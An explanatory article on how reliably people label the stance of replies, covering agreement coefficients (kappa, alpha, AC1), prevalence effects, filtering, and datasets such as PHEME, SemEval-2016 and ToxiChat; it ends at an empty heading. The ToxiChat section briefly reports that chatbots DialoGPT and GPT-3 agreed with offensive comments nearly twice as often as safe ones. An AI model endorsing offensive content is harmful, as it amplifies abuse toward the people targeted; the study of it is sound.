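# Reliability of Human Labels for Stance and Endorsement

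## What is a relational label, and how is its reliability measured?

Stance annotation is the practice of having people read a text and record which side it takes on something outside it, most often the message it answers. Researchers use the labels to follow rumours and political arguments online, and to train software to label large numbers of posts. The same reply can take opposite sides of an issue depending on the message it answers. Suppose Ana writes on a neighbourhood forum that the council is finally closing Mill Street to cars, and Ben writes that the street should stay open. If Carla answers Ana with "Exactly, and it's about time", she endorses Ana's message and opposes Ben's. If she posted the same reply under a message announcing that the council was finally dropping the plan, she would be siding with Ben.

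A stance is the position a text takes toward a target, such as an earlier message, a claim or a person. Endorsement is a stance that accepts or sides with the target, openly or by implication. Both are relational labels, which an annotator (the crowd worker, trained rater or expert who assigns the label) can give only by comparing the text with something else. People treat an intrinsic label, by contrast, as a property of a single text. The standard example is toxicity, the usual label for abusive or hateful language, although context may matter there too.

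*A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) starts from two older definitions of stance. Biber and Finegan (1988) define it as a speaker's expressed standpoint and judgement toward a proposition. Du Bois (2007) includes other speakers, defining stance as a single public act in which a person evaluates an object, takes up a position and aligns with somebody else. In five words, Carla rates the closure as good, places herself among the people who wanted it, and aligns with Ana. A single label records only part of that. To capture more, Kiesling, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Interactional Stancetaking in Online Forums*, annotated 68 Reddit threads separately for affect (roughly, the writer's feeling about the matter), investment (how strongly the writer commits to it) and alignment with the other person.

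Tone is a poor guide to stance. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition. Its example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", is cheerful in tone but negative toward Trump. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives an example of the reverse, "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy. Hardalov and colleagues point out that when a dataset leaves the target unstated, the task becomes similar to sentiment analysis, which rates tone.

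AI developers also collect human judgements of AI outputs. They use some, called reward data, to train a model that scores outputs during further training. They use others, called oversight labels, to evaluate the AI or to train or test an automatic monitor. Either kind can be relational, for instance when an annotator decides whether a chatbot's answer endorsed a user's false belief.

### Two label schemes

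Most stance datasets use some version of agree, disagree and neutral, commonly worded as "favor", "against" and "neither". Annotators use these labels to classify the author's stance toward a given target. *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree* (Zhang, 2026) traces the scheme to studies of congressional speeches and online debates, where speakers openly take sides. SemEval-2016, a competition in which research teams built systems for a common dataset, applied it to tweets about targets such as Hillary Clinton or climate change. The scheme fits tweets less well because a tweet can support its target in one respect and attack it in another.

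The other main scheme comes from research on rumours and has four labels, which are support, deny, query and comment. Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, used it for Twitter threads that grew out of an unconfirmed report. A reply supports or denies the truth of the rumour, queries it by asking for more evidence, or comments without clearly helping to judge whether it is true. "Support" here refers only to the rumour's truth, so somebody who believes a report of a hostage-taking supports the rumour but presumably does not approve of the hostage-taking.

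The target is also easy to get wrong. One of their example threads starts with a tweet about a siege in Sydney that mentions ISIS flags on display in a café. A user asks its author how she knows whose flag it is and whether she can confirm it. Another user answers that question with "no she can't cos it's actually not". The correct label for this answer is "deny" because the scheme fixes the target as the rumour at the top of the thread, two messages up. An annotator who saw only the answer could not label it at all, and one who took the question as the target might well label it as agreement because it shares the questioner's doubt.

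Most work in the field uses one of these schemes or a variation. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) reports that schemes usually have two to four classes. An early rumour study by Qazvinian and colleagues (2011) used five, including "endorse" and separate classes for "neutral" and "unrelated".

The class for replies that take no clear side causes the most trouble. Datasets call it neutral, comment or neither, and it includes jokes, side remarks, mixed opinions and unstated agreement. Derczynski and colleagues argue that comments in their own data often carry implicit support, since the absence of dispute is a soft signal of agreement. If endorsement can be implicit, then some of those replies are endorsements labeled as comments. The class is also very large. A program that answered "comment" for every tweet in their test set would be right 74% of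 the time.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated labelling, by the same or other people, gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a label captures what it is meant to measure. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability by comparing a mercury thermometer whose readings vary by 0.1°C with an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but its readings may not be valid, since they could all be off by two degrees.

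Suppose Carla's reply was sarcastic, as anyone who knows her would have recognized, but three annotators who don't know her all mark it as agreement. Their reliability on that item is perfect, but the label is wrong. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, similarly note that two witnesses to the same event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. A lack of reliability, however, is evidence against validity, because if annotators contradict one another, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data.

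A stance label is often considered correct if it matches the author's actual position, but almost nobody asks the author what that position is. Social scientists do ask people directly. *Improving Stance Detection by Leveraging Measurement Knowledge from Social Sciences* (2022) describes the usual survey method, in which respondents rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with each statement, and the researcher checks that the statements together cover every aspect of the target. An annotator instead infers the position from a line or two of text. High agreement among annotators shows that readers interpret the text the same way, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that their interpretation matches the author's position.

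Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the annotators worked independently. Krippendorff, who wrote the standard textbook on content analysis, calls for at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria and following written instructions fixed in advance. Annotators who discuss hard cases before settling on a label may produce better labels, but Artstein and Poesio explain that those labels can no longer show whether other people would reproduce the result.

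### The formulas

Raw agreement (Aₒ, for "observed agreement") is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same item the same label. With two annotators, this is the share of items on which they match. With three, it is stricter than a majority vote. If two people choose "deny" and one chooses "comment", a majority chose "deny", but only one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores 0.33.

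The trouble with raw agreement is that some of it comes free. Artstein and Poesio give the case of a dataset in which 95% of items belong to one class. Two annotators who assigned labels at random, in those proportions, would match on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing. Fewer classes also mean more accidental matches. Chance-corrected coefficients therefore subtract an expected agreement, Aₑ, and divide by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond it:

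coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than the expected level. The coefficients differ in how they calculate Aₑ.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. If annotator A puts a share aₖ of the items in class k, and annotator B puts a share bₖ there, then

Aₑ = Σ aₖ × bₖ

with the sum running over all classes. This is how often they would match if each kept to their own habits and ignored the texts.

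Fleiss's kappa works for any number of annotators. It pools everybody's labels, takes pₖ as the overall share of class k, and sets

Aₑ = Σ pₖ²

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If every mismatch counts the same, Dₒ is 1 − Aₒ, and Dₑ is Fleiss's 1 − Aₑ with a small correction for sample size, so alpha and Fleiss's kappa are nearly equal. Alpha can also handle missing labels and give mismatches different weights. For example, a researcher might count support versus deny as a full disagreement and support versus comment as half of one. This is sensible for stance, but alpha then depends on the chosen weights, so studies that use different weights are hard to compare.

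Gwet's AC1 has the same outer form as kappa, with

Aₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of classes. With two classes, one of them at share p, this is 2p(1 − p).

The choice between Cohen's kappa and the pooled coefficients affects how disagreements about stance are counted. Suppose one annotator reads silence as consent and marks many replies as endorsements, while another requires the word "yes". Cohen's kappa counts part of their disagreement as expected and so discounts it, whereas the pooled coefficients of Fleiss and Krippendorff do not. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled coefficient for measuring reliability, because the aim is usually to learn how the procedure would work with other annotators. In practice the gap is small. In one of their studies, with 18 annotators, alpha and a version based on each annotator's own habits never differed beyond the third decimal.

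### The same 85%, twice

Kappa and AC1 can differ greatly. For example, two annotators might label 200 replies in each of two datasets as "support" or "deny" and match on 170 of them each time, a raw agreement of 85%. The classes are equally common in the first dataset, but in the second each annotator labels only 20 replies (10%) as "deny".

| | "Deny" at 50% | "Deny" at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "support" | 85 | 165 |
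| Both chose "deny" | 85 | 5 |
| Annotators split | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

With raw agreement of 0.85 and equal classes, every coefficient has an expected agreement of 0.50 and a value of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. With "deny" at 10%, kappa's expected agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17. AC1's expected agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.82. The prevalence effect is the fall in kappa and alpha when one class dominates, while raw agreement stays high.

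Although the annotators matched on 170 replies in both datasets, the kappa of 0.17 reflects real disagreement about "deny". Of the 20 replies that one annotator marked "deny", the other marked only 5 the same way. Artstein and Poesio show that under heavy skew, kappa mostly reflects this proportion. If δ is the share of items on which both annotators chose the rare class, and ε is half the share on which they split, then kappa is δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε) when both annotators use each class at the same rate. The first fraction is the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other confirmed. Here it is 0.25 and the second fraction is 0.08, which gives the 0.17 in the table. Artstein and Poesio regard the low value as justified because reliability means being able to tell the classes apart, and when nearly everything is "support", annotators can match often without doing so.

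### Why no single coefficient settles the matter

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports that Gwet objects to how kappa calculates expected agreement, which uses all the labels as if annotators had assigned every one at random. AC1 instead assumes that annotators are sure about most items and guess on a few. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) sets out the derivation. If a guessing annotator flips a fair coin, two labels match half the time whenever at least one of them is a guess, so chance agreement is half the share of items that involve guessing. That share can't be observed, so Gwet approximated it by 4p(1 − p), reasoning that an even split between classes may be a sign of guessing. Half of that is the 2p(1 − p) in the formula.

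Vach and Gerke object that 2p(1 − p) is also the probability that two independent annotators who use the classes at the same rates will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. At a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the classes become more lopsided, even though accidental matches become more common. It also can hardly be low when the classes are very lopsided. Two annotators who each put 90% of items in one class must match on at least 80% of all items, and at that minimum kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. In the skewed dataset above, annotators who ignored the replies would match on about 82% of them and get an AC1 of 0.78, only slightly below the actual AC1 of 0.82. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulations. With independent random labels and a class frequency of 20% or 80%, AC1 averaged about 0.53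 and the pooled kappa about zero.

The case for AC1 rests largely on examples where kappa looks absurdly low. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators sort 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. They report 84% agreement, a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88, and conclude that AC1 would always be appropriate. The 84% is evidently the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed; counted by pairs, agreement is about 89%. One evaluator put 4 trials in the community class, another 6 and the third none, and the reported figures are consistent only if just one trial got that label from two evaluators. If the purpose was to find the community trials, the kappa of 0.04 fairly reflects how poorly the evaluators agreed on which trials those were.

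A better argument for AC1 is its stability. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which its value varied less from sample to sample than those of several versions of kappa, especially with small samples and skewed classes. For the trials just mentioned, the 95% confidence interval around kappa ran from −1 to 1, so 57 trials with so few in the rare class were not enough to narrow down kappa's value at all. Kraemer and colleagues argued in 2002 that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike. On that view, the remedy is a sample with more of the rare class rather than a different measure.

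Kappa's assumption about guessing seems the more realistic of the two for stance labels, though this is a judgement. An annotator who has read forty comments in a row and meets an unclear reply will probably guess "comment" again rather than choose among the labels with equal chance, and kappa discounts guesses that follow the common class. Still, raw agreement is more useful than a kappa of 0.17 for estimating how many labels in a whole dataset are likely to be right.

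The same dispute comes up when people check AI systems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for two annotators who judged sampled output from an automatic pipeline that tracks AI harms through social media commentary. Most of the output was correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator chose the dominant class every time. If one person always answers "correct", observed and expected agreement both equal the other person's rate of "correct", so kappa is zero whatever that rate is. The paper attributes the zero to skew and calls reliability strong based on the high AC1 and raw agreement. On those subsets, however, the high AC1 is equally compatible with two careful annotators judging very good output and with one annotator having stopped looking, and the labels are not enough to determine which happened.

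AC1 can rise when a scheme includes classes that nobody uses, which matters when comparing schemes with different numbers of classes. In the balanced dataset above, adding an unused "query" class lowers AC1's expected agreement from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises AC1 from 0.70 to 0.80, while kappa doesn't change. Menzner and Leidner found a related effect in a small example where three annotators could mark any of 31 kinds of bias in news sentences. When they dropped the 20 kinds that nobody had used, AC1 fell from 0.90 to 0.65, and the pooled kappa stayed at 0.23.

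Verbal scales make the problem worse. On the best-known scale for kappa, proposed by Landis and Koch, agreement is "moderate" above 0.40, "substantial" above 0.60 and "almost perfect" above 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted the bands were arbitrary. On this scale, the same 200 pairs of labels in the skewed dataset show "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1, which is why Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the scale for AC1. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Krippendorff's threshold is stricter than Landis and Koch's scale, at 0.80, with 0.67 as a tentative lower limit in his earlier work.

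Menzner and Leidner decline to name a best coefficient. They advise choosing the chance model before seeing the results, and reporting raw agreement, the frequency of each class, per-class agreement and a confidence interval alongside the coefficient. Per-class agreement is the most useful of these for stance, because denials are often the labels people want and are nearly always the rarest. Even per-class agreement can hide a lot. In a handbook chapter, Artstein warns that a single coefficient for a whole dataset can mask differences between items and between annotators. For example, a kappa of 0.5 may come from replies that are all somewhat unclear, or from clear replies and one annotator who always reads silence as endorsement.

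## How often do people agree about the stance of a reply?

Published agreement on the stance of replies ranges from around 60% to almost 90%. The lowest figures come from crowd workers who labelled entire threads, and the highest from small groups of colleagues, some of whom labelled replies chosen because they were likely to take a side. The percentages also measure different things, which makes them harder to compare.

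### Rumour threads

PHEME, a research project on rumours in social media, produced one of the main collections of labelled replies. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, drew 330 Twitter threads at random from a larger set about nine news events, such as the Sydney siege and the Germanwings crash. The threads contained 4,842 tweets, which 233 crowd workers labelled by answering questions on stance, certainty and evidence. They made 68,247 judgements, or about 14 per tweet across these questions. For a reply, the stance options were the support, deny, query and comment labels described earlier, in slightly different words. For the tweet that opened a thread, they were "supporting", "denying" and "underspecified".

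Workers' stance judgements matched the majority label 63.7% of the time overall, but 81.1% for opening tweets and only 62.2% for replies. Zubiaga and colleagues attribute the gap to opening tweets being less ambiguous and needing less context. Chance matches were also more likely for opening tweets, because workers had one fewer option to choose from and people who start a rumour thread presumably almost always support the rumour. Stance was not unusually hard for these workers, who matched the majority on replies less often when judging how certain the author sounded (59.8%) and what evidence the author gave (58.3%).

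These percentages measure how often individual judgements matched the majority vote, which gives a higher number than the pairwise agreement defined earlier. Pairwise agreement on PHEME's replies was therefore below 62%, by an unknown amount.

An earlier pilot, *Crowdsourcing the Annotation of Rumourous Conversations in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015), includes a pairwise figure. One of the researchers labelled eight threads with 208 replies, and a journalist on the project labelled a third of the same material. They chose the same label 78.57% of the time across all the questions. Two people who know a scheme well can evidently agree more often than a crowd, although the sample was small and the figure doesn't isolate stance.

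Derczynski and colleagues reused the 297 English threads as training data for RumourEval (SemEval-2017 Task 8) and added 28 threads for testing. They quote the same 63.7%, 81.1% and 62.2%, so RumourEval's figures are not a second measurement. About 2,900 of the 4,519 training tweets (64%) have the label "comment", so a program that always answered "comment" would match the majority label about as often as the average worker did. The workers did find denials and queries, which the program would not, but a raw match rate of 63.7% is weak evidence that they could reliably tell the classes apart.

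### Arguments on Reddit, Twitter and Truth Social

Pougué-Biyong, Semenova and colleagues (2021) put far more effort into training annotators for *DEBAGREEMENT*. Their data consists of comment-reply pairs from five Reddit forums, on Brexit, climate, Black Lives Matter and the two main US parties. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied 529 annotators, who took courses on the political background, attended webinars and passed quizzes. The company chose them by their performance on 74 pairs that the researchers had labelled. Three to five annotators then marked each pair as "agree", "neutral", "disagree" or "unsure". They could see the original post and consult a ten-page instruction document.

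Annotators agreed unanimously on only 33% of the pairs. The researchers attribute the disagreement to nuance, sarcasm and varied writing styles, and add that the line between a neutral reply and a positive or negative one may be blurred.

Full agreement is a strict measure, and it gets stricter with more annotators. If three annotators had labeled each reply, full agreement on 33% would imply a pairwise agreement of at most 55%, because only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees in a two-to-one split. With five annotators, pairwise agreement could be as high as 73%, because six of the ten pairs agree in a four-to-one split. In both cases, about two-thirds of the replies had at least one trained annotator who saw a different stance or was unsure.

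Agreement is much higher in *Stance in Replies and Quotes (SRQ)* (Villa-Cox, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which covers 5,220 responses on Twitter. About half are replies and the rest are quotes, in which a user reposts a tweet with a remark attached. The scheme has six labels because it splits both support and denial into explicit and implicit versions. *A Weakly Supervised Approach for Classifying Stance in Twitter Replies* (Kumar, Villa Cox and colleagues, 2021) reports that the annotators were research students in its authors' own group. Each had to pass a qualification test.

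Annotators also recorded how confident they were in each label. If the first annotator was unsure, they passed the tweet to a colleague, but a confident label could be the tweet's only one. To check this method, the team had a second person label 55% of the confidently labelled tweets. The two labels differed for 13.17% of the rechecked tweets, and for 8.15% they differed even though both annotators were confident. The check did not cover tweets the first annotator was unsure about, and 45% of all the tweets had only one label.

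Villa-Cox and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, but this seems too high. They use an observed agreement of 0.92, which counts a mismatch as agreement whenever the second annotator was unsure. Counting every mismatch as disagreement gives 0.87. They also set expected agreement at 0.33 "as there are three class types", although there are six labels, or four after merging the explicit and implicit ones. This makes little difference with four classes, because the published label counts give an expected agreement of 0.32. If the rechecked tweets had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, kappa would be about 0.81 with four classes and 0.83 with six. Both values are still high, though they describe confident labels from people who work together.

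*TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these reply datasets and uses comments from the social network Truth Social. Two coders judged whether each comment was for, against or neutral toward the claim in the message directly above it. Under the guidelines, coders judge a comment by its substance rather than its tone, and use "neutral" for vague, irrelevant or purely expressive replies and for replies to messages that make no clear claim. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 on an initial subset. The coders then discussed their disagreements and labelled about 750 more comments, of which 60% were "for", 22% "against" and 18% "neutral". If the initial subset had a similar mix, a kappa of 0.76 means the coders agreed on about 87% of its comments.

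The kappa measures the coders' agreement before their discussion, and they may have agreed more often afterwards. It also covers only two coders, so it is weak evidence of how other people would apply the guidelines. In the same project, kappa was 0.70 for whether a post contained an argument at all, which a coder can judge from the post alone. The label for a reply's stance, which depends on another post, was at least as reliable in this project.

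### Stance toward a topic

SemEval-2016 is the standard comparison, although its annotators judged single tweets against a fixed topic, not replies against a message. *A Dataset for Detecting Stance in Tweets*, by Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, describes the data, which covers six targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. At least eight crowd workers labelled each tweet, and they could infer a stance from indirect evidence. For example, a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as "against" Donald Trump. Workers could choose either "neutral" or "no evidence of any stance", but the researchers merged these options because hardly anyone chose "neutral".

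In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), agreement was 73.1%. A footnote defines this as the average share of workers who chose a tweet's majority label, the same measure used in PHEME. Zhang cites the figure as pairwise agreement, which would be lower. For example, if six of eight workers choose one label and two choose another, 75% of workers match the majority, but only 16 of the 28 pairs (57%) agree. With eight workers per tweet, an average of 73.1% could mean pairwise agreement anywhere from about 51% to 69%.

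Agreement varies widely among newer topic datasets. *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a collection of Arabic tweets with three annotators each, has a Fleiss's kappa of 0.564 for stance. Kappa was 0.711 for tweets about a change to the school calendar, but 0.479 for each of two other topics, women driving and electric cars. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit*. Three crowd workers labelled each of 39,600 items for stance toward a topic such as euthanasia or gene editing. Most items were comments shown with the original post. Raw agreement averaged 91.33% and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.82, even though the researchers kept the items on which workers disagreed.

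That is the best evidence that a crowd can agree on stance in large amounts of data, but the reported pairwise agreement and alpha aren't very consistent with each other. On abortion, a pairwise agreement of 92.63% and the published mix of labels would give an alpha of about 0.88, but the reported value is 0.79. On clinical trials, the same calculation gives about 0.91, but the reported value is 0.96. Huang and colleagues may have defined agreement differently or weighted the mismatches. Until that is clear, the 91% is hard to compare with anything else.

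### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Data | Target | Labels | Annotators | Reported agreement | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEME replies (Zubiaga and colleagues) | Opening tweet or parent message | 4 | Crowd workers | 62.2% | Judgements that match the majority |
| DEBAGREEMENT (Pougué-Biyong and colleagues) | Parent comment | 4, with "unsure" | 3–5 trained annotators | 33% | Pairs with full agreement |
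| Stance in Replies and Quotes (Villa-Cox and colleagues) | Parent tweet | 6 | 1 student, with a second for 55% of confident labels | 86.83% | Second labels that match a confident first label |
| TruthStance (Ameen and colleagues) | Parent message | 3 | 2 coders | Kappa 0.76 | Agreement beyond chance on an initial subset |
| SemEval-2016 (Mohammad and colleagues) | Topic | 3 after merging | At least 8 crowd workers | 73.1% | Judgements that match the majority |
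| *Mawqif-XT* | Topic | 3 | 3 annotators | 62.95%; kappa 0.564 | Tweets with full agreement; agreement beyond chance |
| Bioethics comments (Huang and colleagues) | Topic | 3 | 3 crowd workers | 91.33%; alpha 0.82 | Averages over six topics |

The same set of labels can yield very different percentages depending on how agreement is measured. Suppose three annotators label 100 replies, agree fully on 60 of them and split two to one on the other 40. Full agreement is 60%, pairwise agreement is 73%, and 87% of the judgements match the majority. A reader who assumed these figures came from different datasets would think that one group of annotators was far better than another.

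Correcting for chance doesn't solve this, because it can reverse which of two tasks looks harder. The annotators for *Mawqif-XT* labeled each tweet for sarcasm as well as stance. All three agreed on sarcasm for 80.42% of the tweets and on stance for 62.95%, but kappa was slightly lower for sarcasm (0.526) than for stance (0.564). The likely reason is the prevalence effect, since most tweets are presumably not sarcastic and annotators can often match by choosing that label.

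Label sets differ most in how they treat replies that take no side. RumourEval has a single "comment" class for them. *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on social media conversations, splits them into elaborating, neutral and unrelated replies, and has another label for replies with several equally reasonable readings. Two annotators who would both have chosen "comment" can choose different MMDS-Bench labels even if they agree on whether the reply supports its target.

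Selecting annotators also raises agreement. Scale AI chose people who labelled the 74 test pairs as the researchers had, and Mohammad and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who matched the researchers' labels on less than 70% of the check questions. This removes careless workers, as intended, but it can also remove careful ones who read replies differently from the researchers. The remaining annotators will agree more than an arbitrary group would, partly because they read replies more like the researchers do.

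Even with the same annotators, agreement depends heavily on the topic. Zhang had three graduate students label 60 tweets on each of five targets from existing datasets. Two of the targets, Anthony Fauci and school closures, came from the same COVID-19 dataset and used the same three labels. The students' pairwise agreement was 71% on Fauci and 47% on school closures. A dataset's overall agreement therefore depends partly on which topics its creators picked.

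### How filtering raises reported agreement

Many published datasets leave out the items that annotators found hardest. After collecting the SemEval-2016 labels, Mohammad and colleagues kept a tweet only if at least 60% of its annotators had chosen the same label. About 25% of tweets failed this test in their account of all six targets, and 28% in their account of five. Removing these tweets raised agreement from 73.1% to 81.85% without any change to the labels. From these figures, average agreement on the discarded tweets works out at about 51%, or roughly four annotators out of eight.

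The 60% rule is also fairly lenient. Suppose a tweet is so unclear that each of eight workers flips a coin between "against" and "neither". At least five of them will choose the same label 73% of the time, so most such tweets would pass. Those that passed would have an average agreement of 69% by the measure Mohammad and colleagues used. The real tweets had much higher agreement, so most were not labeled at random, but some of the published labels probably reflect luck because the filter keeps some tweets that are just as ambiguous as those it removes.

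Pougué-Biyong and colleagues started with 49,140 pairs and dropped 6,246 (13%) because the final label was "unsure" or because fewer than two thirds of the annotators agreed. With three annotators, a two-thirds rule excludes only the pairs on which all three chose differently. Three people picking at random among "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" would meet this rule 78% of the time. If the 33% with full agreement refers to all 49,140 pairs, then at most 38% of the published pairs had full agreement, so the filter kept most of the pairs on which annotators disagreed. The published dataset has one label per pair, so anyone who uses only that label can't tell a unanimous "disagree" from a two-to-one "disagree".

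Filtering makes sense for comparing two programs, because the test items need a defensible answer and a tweet on which eight readers split evenly doesn't have one. Mohammad and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded tweets include some that were difficult as well as some that workers labelled badly. Other people go wrong when they treat accuracy on the remaining tweets as accuracy on tweets in general. Zhang suspects that the discarded SemEval tweets disproportionately expressed mixed attitudes, such as accepting climate science while opposing a carbon tax. That seems plausible, but it is a guess, because Zhang's own samples came from the published datasets, which exclude those tweets. An alternative to discarding tweets is to record the annotators' doubt. *SCRum-9* (2025) does this by requiring annotators who are unsure to give a second choice as well.

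### Replies that never reached an annotator

Researchers filter out some replies before anyone labels them. Pougué-Biyong and colleagues removed comments with fewer than 10 or more than 100 words, comments with links, and everything below the first exchange under a top-level comment. Carla's "Exactly, and it's about time" would have been too short to include. Villa-Cox and colleagues wanted more denials, so they kept only responses that contained a contentious term, such as "liar", "hoax" or "not true", or a link to a fact-checking site. They also kept only direct responses to original tweets. Ameen and colleagues excluded posts with fewer than three direct replies and looked only at threads that began with an argument.

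It isn't clear whether these choices raise or lower agreement. A short reply can be easier to label than a paragraph with two opinions, but a reply like "Sure." can be impossible to label. Replies deep in a thread are probably harder on average, because the reader has more to keep track of. Searching for words like "liar" almost certainly makes denials easier to spot, and explicit denial was the most common label in the resulting dataset.

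PHEME is the closest of these datasets to raw replies, because the workers labelled every tweet in the sampled threads and the researchers kept the difficult ones, but it covers only widely shared rumours. For replies about such rumours, it is safe to conclude that ordinary crowd workers choose different labels at least a large minority of the time. The Reddit data supports a similar conclusion for political arguments labelled by trained annotators. About two thirds of the pairs had at least one dissenter, even after the researchers had removed very short and very long comments.

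Neither result gives a general rate for replies on the internet, most of which are not about breaking news or party politics. A high figure from a filtered dataset doesn't provide one either, because a program or person labelling raw replies will also encounter the kind that SemEval excluded, which made up a quarter of its tweets. These percentages also don't separate careless labelling from real ambiguity. When one worker in five disagrees with the rest, that worker may have misread a clear reply or reasonably taken an unclear one as a denial. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to ask the same people again later or have them explain their choices.

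## Are stance labels less reliable than toxicity labels?

Stance labels are not consistently less reliable than toxicity labels. One well-documented comparison found much lower chance-corrected agreement on stance, but several others found a tie or the reverse. Separate datasets differ too much in their annotators, topics and filters for a fair comparison, which requires the same people to label the same material for both stance and toxicity. A handful of studies do this, although their toxicity labels vary from offensiveness to nastiness to whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

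### ToxiChat

The result that looks worst for stance labels comes from ToxiChat, a dataset of 2,000 Reddit threads. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) added replies from two chatbots to each thread and had five crowd workers label it. The workers marked whether each comment was offensive toward a person or group, and whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward every earlier comment.

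Raw agreement was slightly higher for stance (85.1%) than for offensiveness (82.8%), but Krippendorff's alpha was much lower (0.22 against 0.42). Whether stance looks harder to label than offensiveness therefore depends on the measure.

The study mainly tested whether chatbots had learned bad behavior from Reddit. People agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered and 13% of the safe ones. The two chatbots, DialoGPT and GPT-3, were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Those models date from 2019 and 2020, so that finding is out of date. The agreement figures are still useful because they describe human readers.

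### How much of the gap comes from rare labels?

Since alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, the published figures are enough to recover the expected disagreement:

Dₑ = Dₒ / (1 − α)

If every mismatch counts the same, expected disagreement is 0.172 / 0.58, or about 0.30, for offensiveness and 0.149 / 0.78, or about 0.19, for stance. The lower figure for stance means that workers chose one label nearly all the time. Baheti and colleagues report about ten neutral labels for each "agree" and forty for each "disagree", which gives an expected disagreement of 0.20, close to the 0.19 calculated here.

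| ToxiChat, crowd workers | Offensiveness | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| Observed disagreement | 0.172 | 0.149 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Implied expected disagreement | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Implied share of the commonest label | 82% "safe" | 90% "neutral" |
| Chance that a second worker repeats a rarer label | 53% | 29% at most |

If stance kept its raw agreement but had the same expected disagreement as offensiveness, its alpha would be 1 − 0.149/0.30, or 0.50, which is higher than the 0.42 for offensiveness. On this calculation, the rarity of "agree" and "disagree" more than accounts for the gap.

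However, that calculation makes stance labels look too reliable. Workers tend to split on replies that take a side, so raw agreement would probably have fallen if there had been more of them. A fairer method is to hold the workers' error rates fixed and change only how common the rare label is. Suppose that 22% of comments are offensive, and that each worker independently catches 66% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. These rates reproduce ToxiChat's raw agreement and alpha for offensiveness. If workers made errors at the same rates on replies of which only 9% took a side, alpha would be 0.32. Rarity would then explain about half of the gap in alpha.

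Other error rates fit the offensiveness figures equally well. If workers wrongly flagged only 2% of safe comments, rarity would not lower alpha at all. If they wrongly flagged 8%, rarity would lower alpha to 0.18, which is below the actual figure for stance. ToxiChat's alphas are therefore compatible with workers being just as good at judging stance as offensiveness, or clearly worse.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the stance labels, which is that a single worker's "agree" or "disagree" was not very reliable, whatever the cause. When one worker marked a comment as offensive, another did the same about half the time, but when one marked a reply as "agree" or "disagree", another chose the same label less than a third of the time.

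The study's design partly caused this rarity. Because offensive language is rare in a random sample, Baheti and colleagues chose half of the threads from those whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. They did nothing similar for agreement. They also asked for a stance toward every earlier comment, and many comments have little to do with a message two or three places above them. Both choices made neutral labels more common. Their comparison with PHEME's figure of about 62% is doubtful because PHEME had a much smaller neutral class and its figure isn't pairwise.

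### Chatbot replies and combined labels

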